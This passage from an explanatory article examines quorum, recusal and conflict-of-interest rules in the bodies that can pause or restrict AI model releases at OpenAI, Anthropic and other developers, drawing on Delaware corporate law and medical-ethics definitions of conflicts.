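# Quorum, recusal and conflict-of-interest rules in the bodies that can pause or restrict AI models

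## Which bodies can pause or restrict an AI model

Companies that develop advanced AI models have to decide whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and who may use it for what. Several involve a board of directors, a board committee, a trust or an internal staff group in these decisions. A safety decision body is any body that decides, reviews or advises on such matters. A pause or restriction is a decision to stop or delay a model's training or release, or to limit who may use it and for what purposes. Whether a body can impose one depends on its formal powers and on its rules of procedure, which are often harder to find.

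Suppose a company has finished a model and plans to release it in a week, but its testers report that the model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A five-member safety committee must decide whether the release goes ahead on schedule. Two members own shares that would gain from the release, and a third is travelling and hard to reach. The members need to know who may vote, how many of them must be present, and what happens to the model if the committee cannot decide.

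Who may vote depends largely on conflicts of interest. A member has a conflict of interest when a second interest, such as equity, a job or another office, could sway their judgement on the matter the body exists to judge. The two shareholders have such a conflict. Recusal means withdrawing from a particular matter because of a conflict, whereas a member who abstains, for whatever reason, takes part in the meeting but does not vote.

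A quorum is the minimum number, or kinds, of members who must take part for a decision to be valid. If a five-member committee has a quorum of four, and its two shareholders recuse themselves and no longer count towards the quorum, the other three cannot act. The voting threshold is the number or share of votes needed to pass a decision. A share may be counted against the votes cast or against all members, and the choice can change the result. If two members vote to delay a release, one votes against and two abstain, the delay passes under a rule requiring a majority of votes cast but fails under one requiring a majority of all members, which would take three votes. The default outcome is what happens to the model when the body reaches no valid decision. Without a quorum, a release that needs the committee's approval is blocked, while one that proceeds unless the committee objects goes ahead.

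Quorum, recusal and conflict-of-interest rules affect a body's legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected by its decisions accept that it had the right to make them and followed a fair procedure. They also affect how easily the body can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those it is supposed to check. How much each rule matters depends on the body's place in the decision-making chain.

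### The chain at OpenAI

At OpenAI, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report and planned protections into a Safeguards Report. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews both reports, judges how dangerous the model's abilities are and how much risk would remain with the safeguards in place, and makes a recommendation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause in OpenAI's framework that allows leadership to decide without the group's participation.

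The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the chief executive. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company. In the framework text that Stelling and colleagues quote, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. An October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, as Stokel-Walker describes it, gives the committee itself explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Under the memorandum, the committee, which is smaller than the board, can therefore order a halt without waiting for enough directors to meet and agree.

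Under either account, a release does not require the SSC's consent, so the chief executive's decision stands if the committee does not meet or cannot agree.

### The chain at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Every three to six months, internal experts draft a Risk Report covering all publicly deployed models and some that only staff use. After internal criticism, the report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. They then share their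 decision with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company.

New models often come out between Risk Reports. If one is significantly more capable than its predecessors, the company must publish a separate risk analysis, and the officer has a standing duty to approve relevant deployment decisions. The policy has no provision for disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

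The two cannot act alone in one case. Anthropic may use a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, arguing that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. If that argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't say who judges whether the role is major, but the chief executive and the officer run the process, so they presumably make that judgement first. By contrast, a report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT judges it so. For the most capable models, this triggers a mandatory outside review.

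This arrangement dates from 2026 and followed a change in what the company promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, of September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still contained a commitment to pause the training of more capable models, but it provided for prompt action to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could supply at once.

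The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both concerning models able to automate AI research. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. An April revision stated explicitly that the company may still pause in any other circumstances. Another revision that month let the LTBT request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's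 change log.

This relies on judgement more than a fixed trigger would, because someone has to assess how close the competitors are and how good their safeguards look. So who makes the assessment and what they stand to gain matter more than they did in 2023.

Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the October 2026 prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the officer have the final say, but the policy is voluntary and the board can amend it after consulting the LTBT.

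### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other large developers publish less about who decides. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework that Stelling and colleagues examined refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it, but doesn't name them. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee had a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures.

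Microsoft's framework is clearer about responsibility and gives designated senior executives the authority to manage risk. The company also has an advisory committee on AI ethics, AETHER, which predates these frameworks. Meta's framework mentions a leadership team and commits the company to stop development if its mitigations fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on its list. A model that only matched what others already offer would not qualify. xAI reserves the option of temporarily shutting down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but its framework contains almost nothing about who would decide.

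At OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, named executives make the final decision. The South Korean company Naver is an exception to this general pattern because its framework gives the decision to a group, either the board or a risk management committee.

### Advising, deciding, reversing and appointing

The bodies in these chains hold four different powers, and some hold more than one.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Elsewhere |
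|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | LTBT in ordinary cases; external reviewers | Microsoft's AETHER committee |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designated alternative | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Senior executives at Microsoft; the board or a risk committee at Naver |
| Can reverse or block | SSC; board of directors | Board and LTBT, where marginal risk plays a major role | |
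| Appoints the directors above the deciders | OpenAI Foundation | LTBT for a majority of directors; shareholders for the rest | |

An advisory body's quorum has little legal weight, because the decision-maker may act with or without valid advice. Schuett and colleagues point out that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything. Management can also bypass the board. Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Advisory bodies rely on their credibility, so their most important rules are those that keep conflicted members from shaping the advice and ensure that it reaches the decision-maker in time.

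A quorum rule has no effect when one person decides. Recusal is awkward because if the chief executive steps aside, somebody else must hold the power, and that person probably reports to the chief executive. OpenAI's "designated alternative" could in principle step in when the chief executive has a conflict, though neither published account of the chain links that role to conflicts of interest. A chief executive is also normally responsible for getting products out. For these reasons, effective protection against a conflicted decider usually has to come from a higher body.

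Quorum, voting threshold and default outcome matter most for a body that can reverse a decision. The SSC has to act to stop a release, so every obstacle to its acting favours release. If a halt requires a majority of all members in the committee of five and two members recuse themselves, the remaining three must be unanimous, and one doubtful member is enough to let the release proceed. A strict recusal rule can thus reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder for the committee to halt a release, unless someone adjusts the threshold or appoints substitutes. Under Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure, the same difficulty makes it harder for the company to proceed, because it needs approval from two bodies first.

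Anthropic's board can presumably overrule its chief executive in other cases too, as company boards generally can, but the policy sets out no procedure for doing so.

The power to appoint directors determines who will be on the board next year, but it will rarely settle what happens to a model due out next week. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the LTBT fills a majority of Anthropic's board seats, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

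Here the rules on vacancies and terms of office serve the purpose that quorum rules serve elsewhere. In October 2026, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, listed seven seats on Anthropic's board, four of them for directors chosen by the LTBT. One of those four was empty, which left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders. The vacancy removed the trust's majority and made a tie possible. The chief executive, whom the board oversees, had the deciding vote in a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

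### Twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, made the broadest comparison of these arrangements. They scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, one of which is risk governance. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary provision, and a phrase like "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

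Overall scores were low, with Anthropic first at 34%, OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision its peers had adopted on each criterion would have scored 75%, the widest gap of the four groups. This suggests that companies know how to write governance rules but that most have chosen to write few.

Companies have been more willing to describe the tests a model must pass than to say who can overrule the people applying them. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% on having a board committee that oversees risk, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. On having an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10%, and the rest scored zero. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, an advisory committee. The Emirati company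 G42 also scored 90%, for a management risk committee of four named officers. Most companies had no such committee. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for setting out how they make go or no-go decisions.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, checking whether a commitment was present, not whether it would work. OpenAI's 90% for board oversight therefore does not show whether the SSC could get the votes to stop a release. The governance criteria include risk owners, committees, audits and protection for staff who speak up, but not quorum, recusal or voting thresholds. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came second in governance with 38%. This is a conflict of interest in the sense defined above, although the paper discloses it and publishes the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check the scores.

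The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and five further versions followed between February and July 2026. The current version still designates no risk committee of the board, so the 25% score might not rise by much, although the board must now vote in the marginal-risk case, which a new scoring would have to take into account. OpenAI's memorandum with California fell outside the study because it is not part of a framework, but it strengthens the SSC beyond what the 90% score reflects. The other ten companies' scores are best read as a record of their 2025 texts.

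### Which rules are public

The most detailed conflict rule in Anthropic's policy applies to external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals who do the review, and everyone above them in their reporting line, must also have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there, such as a relative, partner or housemate. Anthropic sets no such condition for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision that the reviewers comment on. The policy also sets no quorum or voting threshold for the board and the LTBT when their approval is necessary.

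For the board, other documents fill part of the gap. The tie-breaking vote that loops describes comes from Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which is public, and Delaware's corporation law supplies default quorum and voting rules for any board whose own documents have none. Corporation law supplies no such defaults for a trust or an internal staff group. The LTBT's rules would be in its trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026, as was a voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. Anthropic has disclosed that trustees serve one-year terms, elect their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. The bar on a financial stake is a conflict-of-interest rule, but it covers only who may be a trustee, not what a trustee should do when a particular matter raises a different conflict.

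OpenAI has published what its Safety Advisory Group reviews and whom it advises, and the SSC's power to halt a release is on record with the State of California. The passages Stelling and colleagues quote on these two bodies contain no quorum, recusal rule or voting threshold, and Stokel-Walker mentions none in describing the memorandum. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom he interviewed, said it was "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires so little disclosure. Stelling and colleagues' extracts from the Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI frameworks contain no such rules either, and Google DeepMind's framework does not identify the bodies concerned.

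## What counts as a conflict of interest in a safety decision

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) defined it in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a fee from a drug company is a secondary interest. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, treats the circumstances themselves as the conflict. A doctor who takes the fee has a conflict even if it never changes a prescription, because the fee raises the risk of undue influence.

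For members of a safety decision body, the primary interest is to judge correctly whether a model's risks are acceptable. Most secondary interests, such as shares or friendships, are legitimate and become a problem only when they influence the decision more than they should, a threshold that depends on the context.

Conflict-of-interest rules apply even when people say that money would never sway them or ask others to judge the decision and not their finances, as those accused of a conflict often do. The National Academies give several reasons for this. Nobody can reliably establish another person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People can also be influenced without noticing it. Most of the people affected don't know enough to judge the decision, and those who do may be able to judge it only after the damage has occurred. The last reason applies fairly strongly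 to AI models, since test results are often confidential and a mistake may come to light only when somebody misuses the model.

Conflict rules focus on money, although the National Academies do not consider it more corrupting than ambition or friendship. Money is easier to identify, measure and compare, so an institution can regulate it more fairly.

### Bias, opinion and expertise

Bias is a systematic skew in someone's judgement, and a conflict of interest is only one possible cause. A specialist in cyberattacks may overlook a model's biological dangers despite having nothing to gain from its release, while a shareholder in the developer may assess the same model fairly. Conflict-of-interest rules don't correct the specialist's blind spot, so a committee also needs members with different backgrounds or outside review.

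A settled opinion is not a conflict of interest. A member who believes that no company should release a model able to design viruses has a view on the primary interest. That view may be wrong or stubborn, but it does not give the member a secondary interest. If opinions counted as conflicts, a company could use the rule to remove the body's most cautious members.

People usually learn how the most capable models work by working for the companies that build them, so those with the knowledge the committee needs often have conflicts of interest. Their secondary interests are the salary, shares and friendships they acquired in those jobs.

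The National Academies also distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which someone has two duties and cannot fulfil both. A doctor may have to choose between keeping a contagious patient's diagnosis confidential and protecting the people the patient could infect. Neither duty is secondary to the other. Company directors face a similar choice when the law requires them to look after both shareholders and the public.

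### When a director gains along with the company

Conflict rules in company law are mainly meant to stop directors from gaining at the company's expense. Suppose a director owns a building worth $8 million and votes for the company to buy it for $10 million. The director gains $2 million, and the company loses the same amount. A conflict rule protects the company and its other shareholders by taking the decision away from the director.

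A decision to release a model is different because it can benefit every shareholder at the expense of people outside the company. Suppose a release would add $2 billion to a company's value but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, of which the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is $5 billion. The company would bear $500 million of that, leaving it with an expected net gain of $1.5 billion, while people outside the company face an expected loss of $4.5 billion. A director with 0.1% of the shares has an expected gain of $1.5 million, and every other shareholder gains in proportion.

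The director's interest here matches the company's but conflicts with the public's, so a test for gains at the company's expense would miss the conflict. A director with a smaller holding would gain less, but even one with 0.001% would still expect to make $15,000 from the release.

Real decisions are rarely this clear, because users also benefit from a release, and lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers can make a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the example, the shareholders would also prefer a delay if the company had to bear more than $200 billion of the disaster's cost. But limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they would never bear the full cost of a large enough disaster.

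### Delaware's test of a disinterested director

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations. Section 144 of the state's corporation law governs transactions in which a director or officer has an interest. The legislature rewrote the section in 2025. A director now counts as disinterested in a transaction or other act only if he or she is not one of the parties, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does.

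For a director, a material interest is an actual or potential benefit, including an avoided loss, that "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". A benefit that goes to the corporation or to stockholders generally does not count. For example, if a release raises the value of ordinary shares, a director's gain on those shares is not a material interest. A bonus payable only if the model launches by a certain date could be one, because it would go to the director alone. A material relationship is a family, financial, professional, employment or other tie that meets the same test of impaired objectivity.

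The definition matters because section 144 protects directors from liability. Courts cannot award damages or undo a transaction because of a director's interest if a majority of the disinterested directors knew the material facts and approved the transaction in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found disinterested must approve or recommend the transaction. An informed vote of disinterested stockholders or proof that the terms were fair gives the same protection.

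Section 144 would seldom apply directly to the general release of a model, because no director is the other party to the transaction. It would apply to a contract that gave a director's own business early access. But the definition reflects how Delaware judges think about conflicts more widely. In a 2026 case over the sale of Whole Earth Brands, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the definition "largely codifies" earlier case law, and cited a 1984 judgment that had already excluded benefits shared by all stockholders.

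The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the 2025 rewrite against a constitutional challenge on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Later rulings concern the rewrite's most generous provision, which applies to companies listed on a stock exchange. If such a company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, courts presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption.

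In *Ayers v. Foley* (2026), Vice Chancellor Will became the first judge to interpret that phrase. Two committees at Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, had approved a $50 million grant of shares to its chairman, William Foley. The judge required specific facts weighty enough to suggest a tie that would impair a director's judgement, and ruled that an accumulation of trivial facts was not enough. The challenge to Foley's grant failed. A second challenge, to the directors' pay, went ahead because the committee members who approved it were setting their own pay.

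In the Whole Earth case, the Court of Chancery found that two directors' financial ties were not enough to overcome the presumption. One director had earned at least $12 million at a company run by Whole Earth's executive chair, but that relationship had ended about ten years before the sale. Another received an average of $169,000 a year from a seat on a different board, to which a man with a material interest in the sale had appointed him. The court still refused to apply section 144's protection at that stage, because directors without conflicts can be grossly negligent, and the board might have been when it approved the sale.

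If an AI company borrowed this definition for its safety committee, the definition would cover a member who was selling the company computing services. It would not cover a member with a large shareholding, and it might well not cover one who had spent ten years working for the chief executive at another firm.

### Shares in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are also public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's founding certificate. A director who owns shares might therefore seem to have a conflict whenever profit and the public's interests diverge, because the director has a personal financial stake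 in the profit.

Under Section 365(c), a director's ownership of stock, or other interest in it, "shall not alone" create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, except to the extent that it would in an ordinary corporation. The exception preserves familiar conflicts, such as that of a director whose class of shares would receive more than the others in a sale. It does not cover a model release that raises the value of all shares alike.

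The provision probably exists so that directors who own company stock can still rely on section 365(b). That section treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Companies often pay directors partly in stock, so if owning it counted as a conflict, many directors would lose this protection in the decisions for which the legislature created it. Section 365(c) adds that when directors without a conflict fail to balance the three interests, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on personal liability and indemnification, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

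The people a release might harm cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance interests. Under section 365(b), directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit or the company's effect on them. Under section 367, only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, holding shares worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2%. In the example above, the public would have no claim under section 365 for its expected loss of $4.5 billion, however the directors had weighed it.

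*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management L.P.*, decided in July 2026, shows how section 365(b) works in practice. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) considered a rescue financing at MPower, a PBC that lends to international students. The two funds offering the money stood to increase their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. One fund's two representatives on the board withdrew from an early vote, and a committee of three other directors later approved the deal. The shareholders who sued conceded that those three were disinterested, so Cook did not have to apply section 365(c). They complained that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook dismissed the case, partly because a better deal concerns only shareholders' financial interests, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the committee failed to inform itself about the other two interests.

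Cook also discussed a closer form of review that Delaware courts use when control of a company changes hands. They use it because some situations can subtly undermine the judgement of directors who have no conflict. Releasing a model under pressure from competitors looks like such a situation. But the courts also look for directors intruding on stockholders' rights, which a decision to release a model does not ordinarily do.

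Under Thompson's definition, unlike Delaware's, a director's shares can create a conflict of interest. A PBC director who weighs profit against public safety has a conflict of obligation, because the law makes both part of the job. Owning shares adds a personal stake in profit, which is a conflict of interest. The case for counting shares is even stronger on a committee whose only task is safety, because the company's profit is a secondary interest there. Section 365(c) applies only "for the purposes of this section", so a company may count shares as a conflict in its own committee's rules, as Anthropic does for the LTBT's trustees.

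### Committees whose members all hold equity

Staff at AI companies commonly receive part of their pay in equity. If every member of an internal safety group holds equity, every member has the same conflict under Thompson's definition. Section 144's test is for directors, so it would not help here even if it counted ordinary shares.

A conflict of interest is harder to manage when every member of a committee shares it. If one member out of five owns shares, the other four can discount that member's arguments or decide without that member. If all five own shares, no one is free of the conflict, and recusing them all would leave no committee. An engineer whose shares make up most of a family's savings has more at stake than a colleague with a small recent grant. But the National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, so a modest holding does not remove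 the conflict.

Employees who sell their shares still have a conflict of interest, because their jobs and promotions depend on the company. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, assess their own employer's plans. This may be tolerable for an advisory group if the people it advises treat its advice as an insider's assessment and someone without the same stake can act on it.

### Directors with other businesses

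OpenAI's board has included several directors with interests in other technology companies. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that Adam D'Angelo belonged to the board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. When Altman returned, D'Angelo stayed on as part of an initial three-member board chaired by Bret Taylor. D'Angelo was chief executive of Quora, whose service Poe gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents on models it buys from OpenAI and others.

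A shareholder's interest nearly always favours release, but D'Angelo's and Taylor's interests could favour either release or delay. A stronger OpenAI model gives Quora's Poe more to offer its users and gives Sierra a better component. But OpenAI also sells its own chatbots and business agents, and a delay to one of those could help Quora or Sierra. Whether either man had a conflict in a given decision, and in which direction, depends on which model it concerned and who was going to buy it. Having such an interest is not evidence that either man acted on it.

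Delaware's test works better for directors' outside businesses than for their shares in the company. A benefit to Sierra does not go to OpenAI's stockholders generally, so the exclusion for shared gains does not apply, and the benefit counts if it is large enough to impair the director's objectivity. If a safety committee adopted the test, a director might have to step aside because their small business would profit from a release, while a colleague with $100 million of the company's shares could stay and vote.

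Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with investments that he and his venture capital firm, Greylock, were making in companies that used OpenAI's technology. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing its own chatbot. An investor with stakes across an industry may have a conflict in most of a board's important decisions. Recusal from each one would leave the investor with little to do and the board a member short, so resigning was simpler.

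### Policy work, public criticism and reputation

Jason Matheny, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, was also chief executive of RAND, a research institute that advises governments on policy. Anthropic said that he stepped down as a trustee in December 2023 to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work. A ban on financial stakes would not have covered this conflict, because no money from Anthropic was involved. Matheny might have been lenient with Anthropic as a trustee because RAND needed its cooperation. He might also have recommended rules at RAND that suited Anthropic, or readers might have suspected him of doing so.

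Matheny's position was partly a conflict of obligation, since both jobs carried real duties and each institution could treat the other's concerns as secondary in its own decisions. Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research non-profit, left the trust in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, where the overlap would have been greater. Avoiding these conflicts meant that the trust lost two of the members who knew most about AI, and both seats were still empty at the end of May.

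A committee member who has publicly criticised the company has expressed an opinion, which is usually not a conflict of interest. One way to check for a conflict is to ask what the member would gain or lose from each possible decision. If only the satisfaction of having been right is at stake, there is little to regulate. A member who is suing the company or advises a competitor has something to gain. A committee may also object to a member who announces how they will vote on a model before seeing the test results, but that is an objection to prejudging the matter, which is separate from a conflict of interest.

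However, safety researchers can also care a good deal about having been right. Someone who finds a serious danger in a well-known model may gain invitations, funding and the respect of colleagues, and usually gains more than someone who finds nothing. *Understanding "interests"*, a historical study of conflicts in healthcare, argues that definitions should explicitly cover non-financial interests, and Shackel (2017), in *The Role of Intellectual Beliefs and Professional Culture*, examines beliefs and professional culture as possible sources of conflict. *Beyond Money*, an article on doctors who refuse to provide treatments on grounds of conscience, goes further and suggests that moral interests may be a stronger source of conflict than money, because they involve both a person's integrity and their standing among people who share their convictions.

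If every reputational interest counted as a conflict, no qualified person could serve. Researchers known for finding models safe also have reputations to protect, as do executives who promised investors a launch date. A workable rule would count reputation only when the person has something specific at stake in the decision. For example, a researcher whose own disputed test produced the warning should not rule on whether the test is sound. Members who have only their general standing in the field to protect should just have to disclose that interest. A committee also cannot rely on ambitious researchers and shareholders to cancel each other out, because their interests differ in strength and nobody can measure the researchers' interest.

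### The case for excluding every equity holder

The argument for keeping everyone who owns equity out of a safety decision has five premises and a conclusion.

1. The committee's task is to judge whether a model's risks to others are acceptable.
2. People who own equity usually gain from a release and bear only a small part of the harm if it goes wrong.
3. The prospect of that gain may influence their judgement, perhaps without their noticing.
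4. Other people cannot reliably detect and correct a bad decision before the harm occurs.
5. Milder measures, such as disclosing the holding, leave the financial incentive in place.
6. The committee should therefore exclude everyone who owns equity.

The first premise fits a committee devoted to safety but not the full board of a PBC, whose directors must also consider stockholders' returns. The argument therefore gives no reason to bar shareholders from the full board. One reply to the second premise is that a disaster could make the shares worthless, which gives long-term holders a reason to be careful. This is true of disasters the company would have to pay for, but it helps less with harms that are hard to trace to one model or too large for any company to cover. The fourth premise is weaker where outside reviewers see the evidence before the release and can delay it, though few companies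 give them that power.

The more serious objection to excluding equity holders is that it would remove almost everyone who understands the model. The people who trained and tested it hold equity, and many outside experts hold equity in a competitor or used to work for the company. A committee without a financial stake may not notice when a test was too easy, or when a safeguard that looks sound has an obvious workaround. The LTBT's membership is some evidence of this. By one account, its three members in mid-2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist and a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

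One reply is to let engineers with equity present evidence, answer questions and argue for a decision, but leave the vote to members who have none. This preserves much of the expertise, though the voters still depend on insiders to tell them what to worry about. Another is to change how safety staff are paid. A company could pay them in cash, or buy back their shares before they join the committee. It would have to offer more cash to compete for them, and they would still be employees. A third is to exclude only people with large holdings, on the model of Delaware's requirement that an interest be material. That keeps more experts on the committee, but someone has to set the limit, and the evidence on small gifts suggests that no limit is entirely safe.

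The argument for excluding equity holders is strongest for the final vote in a body that can stop a release. Such a body needs a few members who can question experts, and it can find them among people who hold no equity in the company. The argument is weakest for a staff group that only advises. That group would lose most of its knowledge, and the chief executive would still control its members' jobs.

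## Who may sit on a safety committee

A rule that keeps equity holders off a safety committee excludes them from every matter the committee considers, while recusal excludes a member from only one. A bar on membership suits a chief executive, who has a stake in nearly every release. A professor whose former student runs a testing firm has a conflict only when that firm's work comes up, so barring the professor would deprive the committee of a useful member in every other discussion.

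A bar on membership is also easier to apply than a recusal rule. The company checks for the tie when it fills the seat, so nobody has to spot a conflict in the week before a launch. Because someone else takes the seat, the committee isn't left a member short, as it would be after a recusal.

### Independent and disinterested

People are usually barred from membership because they lack independence, meaning they have a standing tie, such as a job or a large shareholding, to those the body oversees. A member is disinterested if they have no personal stake in the particular matter being decided. Suppose an outside director has no ties to the developer but owns shares in a rival that would lose sales if a new model came out. That director is independent but not disinterested in the release. The developer's head of security is not independent, but may well be disinterested when the committee chooses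 between two outside testing firms.

The best-known test of independence comes from the US stock exchanges. Under the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules, a director is independent only if the board finds that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Some ties disqualify a director whatever the board finds. These include having worked for the company in the past three years, or having received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it, excluding directors' fees, in any year of that period. A director is also disqualified if he or she currently works for a business whose payments to or from the company exceed $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

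The exchange tests whether directors are independent of management, so even a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify them. A safety committee that copied the test would have to add its own rule on shares. The limit on trade is also generous when the other business is large. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay an AI developer $400 million a year, and the bank's chief executive could still count as an independent director of the developer unless the developer's board judged the relationship material.

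Listed companies normally need a majority of independent directors, and only independent directors may sit on the committees that set executives' pay and nominate new directors. A controlled company, in which one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors, may opt out of these requirements but still needs an independent audit committee. The exemption is usually justified by the majority owner's ability to restrain the managers without independent directors' help, which may protect the owner's money but does not protect people outside the company whom a model might harm. OpenAI's commercial company would probably qualify for the exemption if it listed its shares, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints its directors.

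The stock exchanges do not require a safety committee, so a company that creates one writes its own membership rules. OpenAI has done so several times.

### The SSC in 2024

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training its next flagship model. The committee initially had nine members (OpenAI, 2024). Four were directors: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June when he became a director.

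This committee could only make recommendations to the full board. It had plenty of technical knowledge, but several members would be reviewing safeguards that their own teams had built. Any staff member who wanted to recommend a delay had to do so in front of the chief executive, who also sat on the board.

The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Most of the committee's members were employees, and its recommendations included independent governance, which meant removing them. Altman, Taylor and the five staff members left. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

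The new committee gained power as well as independence. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. It would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That wording doesn't make clear whether the committee could delay a launch alone. The board defined the committee's authority more fully in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

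### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Its original plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI changed the plan after the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened. Both agreed not to oppose the new plan in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists these commitments, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes a largely matching set.

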